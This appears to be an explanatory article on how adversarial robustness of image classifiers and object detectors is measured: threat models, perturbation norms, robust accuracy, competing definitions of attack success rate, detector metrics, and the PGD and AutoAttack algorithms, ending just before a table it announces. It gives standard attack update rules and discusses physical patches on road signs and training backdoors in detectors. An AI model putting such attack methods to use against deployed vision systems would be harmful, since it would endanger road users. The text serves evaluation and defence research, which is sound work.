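# Robust accuracy and attack success rate: measuring adversarial robustness under digital and physical perturbations

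## What a worst-case robustness test measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list, and they mainly report two figures. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each image within stated limits. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the wrong output they wanted. Cars and robots now use such models to process camera images, so these figures matter for altered road signs as well as altered image files.

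The idea is older than deep learning. In 2004, researchers noted that spammers could get past simple mail filters by adding harmless words. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the later work to two groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that a malicious change to an input could make a trained classifier err. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial example".

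### One photograph, two labels

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda with speckle too faint for a person to notice. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the altered picture and notes that the network GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon.

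The speckle looks random but came from a calculation. A network's training cost J(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network, with parameters θ, does worse at giving input x its correct label y. One backward pass through the network yields the slope of J with respect to every pixel value. The attack keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the cost:

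x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

In the panda image, ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values to real numbers.

Such a small step can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers. If, for illustration, a linear score gives each number a weight of size 0.01, pushing every number by 0.007 in its worst direction shifts the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable for the same reason. The underlying cause is still unsettled. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that adversarial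 examples get easier to build as image resolution rises, but could not determine whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is the cause.

An output can be defined as wrong if it differs from the model's output on the original image, from the true label of the altered image, or from the true label of the original. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that these definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the change is small. Robust accuracy uses the original's true label, so an image that the model already mislabels counts as a failure even without an attack.

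### The threat model

A robustness figure has no definite meaning without a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this statement the threat model in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute by experiment or refuted by a trivial experiment.

An untargeted attack aims to make the classifier C return any wrong label, so that C(x′) ≠ y, as when a stop sign is read as anything else. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label y\*, so that C(x′) = y\*, as when the stop sign is read as a speed limit sign. The targeted goal is harder, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that it required only modestly more distortion, and that the difference shrank as resolution increased.

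An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, along with the details of any defence. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides black-box attackers by what they can access: the scores the model returns for a query, only the label it returns, or only training data, which they use to build a substitute model whose adversarial examples may transfer to the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse is not true.

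The set of permitted changes differs so much between studies that Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning-based robotics, warn against comparing success rates directly across threat models. In image work, the set is nearly always defined by a limit on the size of the change.

### How large a change

The change, δ = x′ − x, is a list of numbers with one entry for each pixel value. A norm reduces this list to a single number that measures its size. The table gives the four usual norms for two small changes, each over four pixel values on the 0 to 255 scale.

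| Norm | What it measures | δ = (3, −4, 0, 0) | δ = (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 4 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares | 5 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 7 | 8 |
| ℓ0 | number of values changed (strictly a count) | 2 | 4 |

The change on the left is larger under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but smaller under ℓ1 and ℓ0. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use, so a value of ε is meaningful only when the norm is also given.

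A common budget is ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted it for a public leaderboard on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images. The denominator is 255 because programs usually rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1. On the original scale, the attacker may change each red, green and blue value by at most 8, about 3 per cent of the range, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, because the result must still be a valid image. Attack programs enforce this limit by clipping, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

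The same leaderboard has an ℓ2 division with ε = 0.5, and neither budget contains the other. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, far over 0.5. Using the whole ℓ2 budget on one value changes it by 127 steps, far over the other division's limit of 8. A model can therefore do well in one division and badly in the other.

Croce and colleagues take their perturbation budgets from earlier work, which set them low enough that the true label should stay the same. This makes scoring straightforward and is a large part of why the field uses norms. But a budget chosen this way does not necessarily describe what real attackers do. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" but defend it as a well-defined exercise.

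### The worst case and the average case

True robust accuracy can now have an exact definition. For a classifier f and N test images xᵢ with labels yᵢ,

true robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every permitted δ ]

The bracket with the 1 in front is an indicator, which equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An image that the model labels correctly under all permitted changes except one therefore scores 0, the same as an image it mislabels under nearly all of them. Leaving the image unaltered counts as a permitted change, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model labels correctly.

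Most reliability tests are less demanding than a worst-case test. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to photographs, each at five strengths. A model's score is its average error over all of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measure the probability that a prediction stays correct when the change is drawn at random from a stated distribution. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) describes a continuum from average-case to worst-case performance, due to Rice and colleagues, so a test can also fall between the two.

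A system can perform well on average and still fail badly in the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the failure, whereas an attacker looks for it directly. Goodfellow and colleagues tested networks that classify handwritten digits. Their ordinary network mislabelled 89.4 per cent of adversarial images. Two networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes mislabelled 86.2 and 90.4 per cent, so training on noise made little difference. Training on adversarial images instead reduced the error to 17.9 per cent against the same simple attack.

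Across the 229 trained models of *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually improved robustness to both worst-case and random changes, though it somewhat reduced clean accuracy. Methods aimed at random changes sacrificed worst-case robustness. They still regard the probabilistic measure as more practical, since many applications need only keep the risk of error below a threshold. That seems right for fog, which no attacker chooses, but the measure is a poor guide when a person picks the change. A sticker on a road sign involves both kinds of change, because the attacker picks the pattern but doesn't control the distance, angle or daylight.

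### Why the true number stays out of reach

Checking the indicator by brute force is infeasible. Under ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number settings, so a single photograph can have about 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidate images around it. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method solves every case without its running time growing extremely fast with the size of the problem. Evaluators therefore bound the true value from above and below.

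An attack program searches the permitted changes to an image for one that produces a wrong label, usually by following gradients. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of images on which it finds none. A program called a verifier instead tries to prove that no permitted change can alter a correct label, and certified accuracy is the share of images on which it succeeds.

The order of the three quantities follows image by image. Let c, r and e each be 1 or 0 for a given image: c = 1 if a verifier has proved its label safe, r = 1 if the label truly is safe, e = 1 if the label survived every attack that the evaluators ran. A valid proof cannot cover an image that some permitted change breaks, so c = 1 forces r = 1. If no permitted change breaks the image, no attack can find one, so r = 1 forces e = 1. Hence c ≤ r ≤ e for every image, and averaging over the test set gives

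certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

The argument holds only if the model, test images and permitted set stay the same throughout, the proof is sound, and the attacks stay within the budget. It doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, because true robust accuracy depends only on whether permitted changes that cause errors exist. The attacker's knowledge affects how close a search comes to finding those changes, which is the practical reason for giving testers white-box access.

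Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, supply a worked case on handwritten digits. A cheap verifier certified 14 per cent of the images, and a costlier one, which failed to finish on some of them, certified 22 per cent. Using both in turn certified 36 per cent. The upper bound on robust accuracy was 48 per cent. The true value therefore lies between 36 and 48 per cent, and about one image in eight remains undecided. The network was the same throughout while its certified score more than doubled, so a low certified score may reflect a weak proof method as easily as a weak model. (Confusingly, the paper applies the name "empirical robust accuracy" to the certified share.)

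Attacks err in the opposite direction, because a search with too few steps or a badly chosen step size leaves empirical robust accuracy too high. Brau and colleagues describe many defences that looked robust until someone improved the search. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, but a successful one proves that the model can be fooled on that image, since anyone can feed the altered image in again and see the wrong label.

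### From the object to the controller

The discussion so far has covered numbers given directly to a model. In a camera-guided machine, those numbers come from a camera and several processing steps, which Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) describe in *SoK*, a review of camera security in autonomous vehicles. Light from the scene passes through the lens to a sensor whose elements cannot distinguish colours, so a mosaic of colour filters covers them. Circuits convert the light readings into digital values. An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours and typically reduces the number of bits per pixel; it may also remove noise, rescale, crop and compress the image. The model receives the processed image and sends its output to the software that plans and steers. Some of that software also adjusts the camera's exposure, which affects the images the model receives later.

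A digital attack changes the pixel values given to the model after the camera captures the image. In a deployed machine, this requires access to the data path. An attacker might, for example, intercept camera data before the operating system handles it, which the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists among known attacks. A physical attack changes an object or scene, which a sensor then captures. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks outside the computer by where the change is made. Some alter the scene with patches, posters or textures. Others inject light with lasers or projectors. A smaller group tampers with the camera itself, for instance by putting a translucent sticker on the lens. The location determines which vehicles are exposed, since a patch on a sign can affect every vehicle whose camera passes it, while a lens sticker affects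 only the vehicle it is on.

A digital budget ε does not describe the limits on a physical attacker. An attacker with a printer cannot set 3,072 values individually, and the camera's processing may blur or erase a pattern only a few steps deep. But they can cover part of a sign in saturated colour and shift the affected pixels by 100 steps or more, far outside an 8-step budget. A digital certificate covers a physical change only if the image the camera records is within ε of the one it would have recorded without the change, so it does not cover a bold sticker.

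Carlini and colleagues hold that a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic threat models too, but that success against such changes guarantees nothing further. The second claim follows from the definitions. The first is a judgement, and there is reason to doubt it for some physical attackers, who can't set every pixel separately as a norm-bounded attacker can. Even a physical attack that fools the model may not change how the car steers. It is therefore an open question what a number measured at the model's input can tell us about the effect of changing a physical object.

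## Computing robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) are both computed from the same table, which has one row per test image. Two evaluators with identical tables can still report different figures if they combine the rows differently or divide by different totals.

### From test images to a count

The evaluator fixes the test images and their true labels before running any attack. Dong and colleagues, for example, used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and 1,000 images drawn at random from ImageNet. The model then labels every unaltered image, and the evaluator marks each label right or wrong. The fraction marked right is the clean accuracy.

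Each attack then runs on the images that the model labelled correctly. The rest already count as failures and need no attack.

Every altered image must pass a budget check before it counts as a successful attack. Some attack programs look for the smallest change that causes an error and return it whatever its size. If the budget is 8/255 and the program returns a change of 11/255, the attack has failed under this threat model, even though the model gave a wrong label. Dong and colleagues replace such images with the originals. The evaluator should also keep the best altered image found during the search, which may not be the last, because a search can find an image that the model mislabels and still end on one that it labels correctly. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, build this rule into AttackBench, a framework for comparing attack programs, and note that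 many existing libraries lack it.

With more than one attack, an image counts as robust only if the model labels it correctly under all of them. Suppose a model correctly labels 940 of 1,000 clean images. Attack A causes it to mislabel 400 of those 940, and attack B causes it to mislabel 380. Since 310 images are mislabelled under both attacks, 470 different images are mislabelled under at least one. Robust accuracy is 54 per cent under A alone, 56 per cent under B alone and 47 per cent under both.

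To write the rule as a formula, let sₐ(i) be 1 if the model labels image i correctly both when clean and after attack a, and 0 otherwise. Then

empirical robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minₐ sₐ(i)

The minimum is inside the sum, so the evaluator picks the worst attack separately for each image. Moving it outside would pick the single attack with the lowest average accuracy, which gives 54 per cent in the example and overstates robustness by seven percentage points. Robust accuracy can't be calculated from the separate averages alone. With the same averages, it would have been 16 per cent if A and B had broken no image in common, and 54 per cent if A had broken every image that B broke.

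Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-image rule, though they concede that the worst single attack often gives nearly the same result in practice. They also recommend it because papers that report each attack separately tend to conclude that one defence is stronger against attack X and another against attack Y. That conclusion is of little use to anyone choosing between the defences, particularly if one of the attacks is weak.

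### Three denominators for one attack

ASR has no agreed denominator. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines it as successful attacks divided by total attempts, but doesn't specify whether an image the model already mislabels counts as an attempt. In the example above, ASR can be 50, 53 or 47 per cent. In the last column of the table, C is clean accuracy and R is robust accuracy.

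| Version of ASR | What counts as a success | Calculation | Value | Link to robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | a right label that turns wrong, out of the initially correct images | 470 / 940 | 50% | R = C × (1 − ASR) |
| Total-failure | any wrong label under attack, prior errors included, out of all images | (60 + 470) / 1,000 | 53% | R = 1 − ASR |
| New-error | a right label that turns wrong, out of all images | 470 / 1,000 | 47% | R = C − ASR |

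(New-error ASR equals robust accuracy here only because the attacks broke exactly half of the 940.)

All three versions are in use. Dong and colleagues use the conditional one for untargeted attacks, as do Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. *SoundBreak* (2026), which studies attacks through the audio track on models that also take in images and text, uses it too and explains that this keeps the model's ordinary errors from inflating the rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), which simulates physical attacks on radar target recognition, calls the same quantity the "fooling rate" and averages it over classes, so that each class has equal weight regardless of how many images it contains.

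Cinà and colleagues divide by all images and count every misclassification, which gives the total-failure version of ASR. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also divides by all images and says that ASR gives the same information as robust accuracy, but from the attacker's side. This is exact only if images the model misclassified before the attack count as successes. The documentation for HEART, a software library for testing models under attack, recommends examining the difference between clean and robust accuracy, which is the new-error rate.

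A fourth practice ignores true labels. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, compute ASR over all inputs and count an attack as successful whenever it changes the model's predicted label. They chose ASR because robust accuracy mixes a model's ordinary accuracy with its resistance to attack. But their version measures stability more than correctness, because an attack that turns a wrong label into the right one counts as a success.

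The product rule in the table follows in one line. Let n be the number of images that the model labels correctly when clean, and b the number of those that at least one attack breaks. Clean accuracy is n/N, conditional ASR is b/n, and

C × (1 − ASR) = (n/N) × (1 − b/n) = (n − b)/N = R

The n cancels only because conditional ASR has n as its denominator. The other versions of ASR give the wrong robust accuracy when put into the same formula. The total-failure rate gives 0.94 × 0.47, or 44 per cent, and the new-error rate gives 0.94 × 0.53, or 50 per cent. The correct figure is 47 per cent, but both wrong results look plausible, so the mistake is easy to miss.

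The rule also counts an image misclassified before the attack as a failure, whatever the model predicts afterwards. Some evaluators instead attack every image and measure accuracy on the results, as in the accuracy formula that Dong and colleagues give. A few initially misclassified images may then be classified correctly by chance. If this happened to 20 of the 60 in the example, measured accuracy would be 49 per cent, and the conditional ASR calculated from it would be (94 − 49)/94, or 48 per cent, although the attacks succeeded on 50 per cent of the initially correct images.

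*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of this error. It tested 36 image classifiers on 19 kinds of alteration and compared the true conditional ASR with the one inferred from the drop in accuracy. The inferred rate was too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, although the ranking of the models stayed consistent. The alterations, such as geometric masks laid over the picture, were not optimized against each model, so lucky corrections were probably more common than under a gradient attack.

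### Two models in opposite orders

A second model labels 800 of the same 1,000 clean images correctly. The attacks make it mislabel 360 of those 800, so its conditional ASR is 45 per cent and its robust accuracy is 0.80 × 0.55, or 44 per cent.

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Conditional ASR | Total-failure ASR | New-error ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 94% | 47% | 50% | 53% | 47% |
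| Model 2 | 80% | 44% | 45% | 56% | 36% |

Model 1 is better by robust accuracy and total-failure ASR, and Model 2 is better by the other two measures. No one has made an arithmetical mistake. Model 2 loses a smaller share of its right answers, but it had fewer to lose, and under attack it still gives fewer right answers than Model 1. (With only 1,000 images, sampling error could account for a gap as small as three points.)

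Conditional ASR alone should not be used to rank models. For example, a program that answers "cat" to every picture has a conditional ASR of zero, since no change to the image can alter its answer. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 10 per cent. Robust accuracy measures how many of a model's labels are right under attack, which is what anyone relying on those labels needs to know.

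Conditional ASR is better suited to comparing attacks on one fixed model. The number of initially correct images is then the same for every attack, so all three versions rank the attacks in the same order. But each rate applies only to one attack on one model. Djilani and colleagues report that the success rate of LGV, an attack that builds its altered images on a substitute model, fell from 87.39 per cent to 2.17 per cent against a defence from 2020.

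The practical remedy is to report clean accuracy and robust accuracy together. Readers can calculate all three rates in the table from those two numbers, but they can't recover either number from a conditional ASR alone.

### When the attacker wants a particular label

For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues pick each image's target label at random from the incorrect classes and divide the number of successes by the total number of images. This can slightly inflate the success rate, because the model may already give the target label to the clean image. With ten classes, about 7 of Model 1's 60 initial errors would match a randomly drawn target, adding 0.7 percentage points to the rate without any attack.

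This inflation grows when the attacker uses the same target label for every image, such as one particular speed limit for all road signs. If 100 of the 1,000 test images show that sign, a good model gives nearly all of them the target label, so the targeted ASR is almost 10 per cent before any attack. The evaluator should therefore exclude every image whose true label or clean prediction is the target from both the successes and the denominator.

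Subtracting targeted ASR from 1 does not give robust accuracy. Suppose a targeted attack on Model 1 causes 300 correctly classified images to receive the chosen label and another 100 to receive other wrong labels. Targeted ASR counts only the 300, but robust accuracy must reflect all 400 errors. Targeted attacks are still useful for measuring robust accuracy because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, aiming at each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than one untargeted search.

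The attack success rate also depends on the choice of target. Changing a classifier's label from one dog breed to another usually takes a smaller perturbation than changing it from a dog to a lorry, and a rate over random targets averages easier and harder cases. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish this average over pairs of classes from the rate for the most difficult pair.

### What a curve adds

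Each figure so far applies to a single perturbation budget. To cover other budgets, the evaluator can record the size dᵢ of the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong on each image, with dᵢ = 0 if the model is already wrong. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then the share of images with dᵢ greater than ε, so the same distances give robust accuracy at every budget.

Some attacks search for dᵢ directly. Others only try to cause an error within a fixed budget, so Dong and colleagues use a binary search on each image for those attacks. If the attack succeeds at 8/255, they try 4/255, and if that fails, they try 6/255, and so on. Neither method is guaranteed to find the minimum, so the curve remains an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

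Two hypothetical models, P and Q, are tested on ten images. The smallest perturbations that cause misclassification, in steps of 1/255, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 for P, and 0, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 for Q.

| Budget ε, in steps of 1/255 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of P | 90% | 70% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Robust accuracy of Q | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0% |

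Someone who tested only at 4/255 would recommend Q, and someone who tested only at 8/255 would recommend P. Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two real defences against one attack could also change with the budget. A claim that one model is more robust than another therefore holds for the budgets tested and may fail at others.

The median smallest perturbation is 9.5 steps for P and 7 for Q. This is roughly the budget at which robust accuracy falls to half. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance for attacks without a size limit, because such attacks should eventually succeed on every image, making their success rate an uninformative 100 per cent. Unlike a score at a fixed ε, the median doesn't depend on a budget chosen in advance. But it doesn't show how small a change is enough to alter the labels of the most fragile images. P has the higher median,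 yet a change of three steps or less is enough for it to mislabel three of the images it originally labels correctly, while Q has no images that fragile among those it labels correctly.

Other points on the list can serve the same purpose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report the distortion at which 90 per cent of attacks succeed. For an adversarially trained network that classifies photographs of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change needed fell from 0.000667 at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.0000219 at 400 × 400. On the 0 to 255 scale, these are typical changes of about 6.6 and 1.2 steps per value. With a fixed budget of 8/255, the network might have failed almost completely at both resolutions, which would have hidden the difference.

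Researchers also use the area under the curve to compare attacks. A smaller area means that the attack lowers accuracy at smaller budgets. Cinà and colleagues warn that the area depends on clean accuracy, where the curve starts, so it can't fairly compare results across models with different clean accuracy. AttackBench instead combines all the attacks run on a model into a single lower curve and scores each attack by its distance from that curve. This extends the worst-case rule for several attacks from one budget to every budget.

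Dong and colleagues plot a second kind of curve, which replaces ε on the horizontal axis with the attacker's effort, measured in search steps or queries to the model. If one defence's robust accuracy falls to zero after 10 steps and another's after 100, both have the same final robust accuracy, but the curve shows the difference in effort. That difference matters when the attacker can send only a limited number of queries, but matters little when the attacker has a copy of the model.

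### Counting failures in an object detector

A classifier gives one label per image. An object detector, which finds objects such as pedestrians and signs in a camera frame, returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To make this list, it generates many candidate boxes, discards those below a confidence threshold, and removes near-duplicates that overlap a higher-scoring box. An attack can make the detector miss an object, report one that isn't there, or keep the box in place but change its label.

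Evaluators decide whether a predicted box matches an object's true box using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They commonly require an IoU of at least 0.5. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and under attack the detector draws a box around only the top 90 rows. The IoU is 9,000/20,000, or 0.45, so the pedestrian counts as missed even though the predicted box covers the head and chest.

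The confidence threshold matters as much as the overlap threshold. An attack that lowers a stop sign's score from 0.95 to 0.55 fails if the confidence threshold is 0.5 and succeeds if it is 0.6. *PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark of physical attacks on detectors, also averages its measures over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so that a large drop in confidence shows up even when the object's score stays above the lowest threshold. A detector's ASR is hard to interpret without both the overlap and confidence thresholds.

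Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, define a separate rate for each kind of failure:

- Disappearance: of the objects detected in the clean images, the share that no box in the altered image overlaps sufficiently.
- Mislabelling: of the same objects, the share that an overlapping box in the altered image gives the attacker's chosen label.
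- False appearance: of all images, the share in which the detector returns more boxes than before.

The count for false appearance misses an attack that erases two real objects and invents one, because the total falls. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) avoids this by counting predicted boxes that match no true object. However, its disappearance rate divides by all true objects, so an object that the detector missed before the attack also counts as having disappeared, as it would under total-failure rather than conditional ASR. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) cites a much stricter definition, under which an attack succeeds only if it suppresses every box in the image.

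For mislabelling attacks, *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (2021) chooses target labels that are absent from the original image. Otherwise, if the attacker wants the detector to label a monitor as a sofa, detecting a real sofa behind the monitor could be counted as a success.

The evaluator must also check that the detector no longer reports the true label. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a detector's training so that a small visible mark later triggers an error. These are a different kind of attack, but they raise the same counting problem. In photographs of real traffic signs carrying the mark, one earlier attack on the detector Faster R-CNN had an ASR of 94 per cent, yet the detector still reported the true sign in 99 per cent of cases, usually alongside the false one. *BadDet+* therefore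 reports, alongside the ASR, the share of objects whose true class is still detected.

### Why a fall in mean average precision is not a success rate

The standard metric for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the evaluator ranks all predicted boxes in the test set by confidence and goes down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that match a true object, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision summarises how high precision stays as recall rises, and mAP is its mean over all classes.

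A simple version of average precision is the mean of the precision values at each true object found. If a test set has two pedestrians and the detector's two boxes match them, average precision is 100 per cent. An attack that adds one false box with higher confidence than either moves the correct boxes to second and third place, where precision is 1/2 and 2/3. Average precision falls to 58 per cent, although both pedestrians are still detected.

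*Attack Anything* (2024) computes ASR in digital tests as the proportional drop in mAP, which here would give a success rate of 42 per cent for an attack that hid no one. This method can also understate an attack's success. If a detector has 80 classes and an attack cuts the average precision for stop signs from 80 per cent to zero, mAP falls by only one percentage point.

Reporting the failures separately avoids both problems. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which studies patches against radar image detectors, reports the share of objects missed and the number of false boxes per image alongside mAP, which merges the two effects. Its patch made the detector miss 41 per cent of objects and add about one false box per image.

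Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that ordinary ASR also exaggerates, because it relies on the same overlap rule. A patch may split one pedestrian's box into fragments that each fall below an IoU of 0.5, so ASR counts the person as hidden. The paper proposes a stricter rate that counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches the person's true box. In one test, an existing patch designed on one detector and tried on another lowered mAP from 100 to 32, a drop of 68 per cent. The starting value was 100 because the paper treats the detector's clean output as the truth. ASR was 52 per cent and the stricter rate was 36 per cent.

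Their rate counts images instead of people, and one hidden person is enough for an image to count as a success, so the rate can exceed ASR even though its criterion is stricter. If each of four people in a picture has an independent 20 per cent chance of vanishing, the image has a 59 per cent chance of counting as a success. In another of their tests, the stricter rate was 35 per cent and the ASR was 30 per cent. The rule can also wrongly favour the detector in a crowd, because a neighbour's box may touch the place where a missing person stands. It also assumes that a car would brake for a partial box, which a detector test can't check because braking depends on the whole vehicle.

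For physical tests with a single object, *Attack Anything* replaces mAP with the detection rate, the share of cases in which the detector finds the object. A proportional drop in that rate is much closer to a real success rate than a drop in mAP is. If the detector finds a car in 90 of 100 frames without the patch and in 36 of 100 with it, it has lost 60 per cent of its detections. But the two sets of frames are different photographs, so no one can tell which of the 90 detections the patch would have prevented. A physical test therefore has to compare failure rates with and without the patch under the same conditions.

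## Running a standard digital benchmark

Empirical robust accuracy depends on how well the attack searches for perturbations that fool the model, so research groups can't compare scores if they use different attacks. A standard benchmark gives every model the same attack, test images and perturbation budget. The usual benchmark for image classifiers is RobustBench, which runs a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Two are refinements of projected gradient descent (PGD), previously the most popular test of robustness.

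### Projected gradient descent

The attack on the panda photograph took a single step. PGD takes many smaller ones and recalculates the slope after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

J is the training cost, as before, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. (The cost goes up, but the method keeps the name "descent" because it descends on the negative of the cost.) The attack runs as follows:

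1. Add a random change, within the budget, to the original image.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards to find the slope of the cost at every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value by α in the direction that raises the cost.
4. Bring any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the limit, and clip it to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and check whether the model mislabels the result.

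For example, let ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, and take a pixel value of 100 that the random start moves to 103. If raising the value increases the loss for three steps, it goes to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection brings 109 back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign because the other pixel values have also changed, the next step lowers the value to 106. Under an ℓ2 limit, the projection instead scales down the whole perturbation. With a limit of 0.5, a perturbation of size 0.8 has the change at every pixel value multiplied by 0.625.

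The loss has many local maxima within the perturbation budget, and PGD may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD does. They also trained models on images altered by PGD, and Croce and colleagues found that the best entries on their leaderboard were still variants of this adversarial training.

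### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The user must choose several settings for PGD, and a bad choice makes a model look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) trace many inflated scores to a fixed step size and the usual loss function.

AutoAttack's first attack, Auto-PGD, adjusts its own step size. It starts at 2ε, enough to move a pixel value from one limit to the other, so the early steps range widely over the permitted changes. A 100-step run has checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size did not change at the previous checkpoint. After each halving, the search resumes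 from the best image found so far.

The loss function in this first attack is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true label. A classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. With scores of 10, 8 and 5, the first class gets a probability of about 88 per cent. If a designer multiplies all the scores by 100, the model gives the same labels, but the first class's probability comes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the slope of the loss to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, although the model is no safer.

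The second attack is Auto-PGD with a cost that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If z_y is the score of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores of all, then

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For scores of 10, 8 and 5, with the first class correct, the ratio is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4. The ratio is positive only when a wrong class scores higher than the true one. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class, and runs it once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the clean image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but leaves 990 untried on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

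The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary between the true class and a target class. It treats that boundary as flat at each step, and it also tries nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen square blocks of the image, queries the model for its scores, and keeps each change that helps the attack. It can therefore succeed when gradient masking makes the model's gradients useless.

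The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for four published CIFAR-10 defences that Croce and Hein tested at budgets of 8/255 or just under. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

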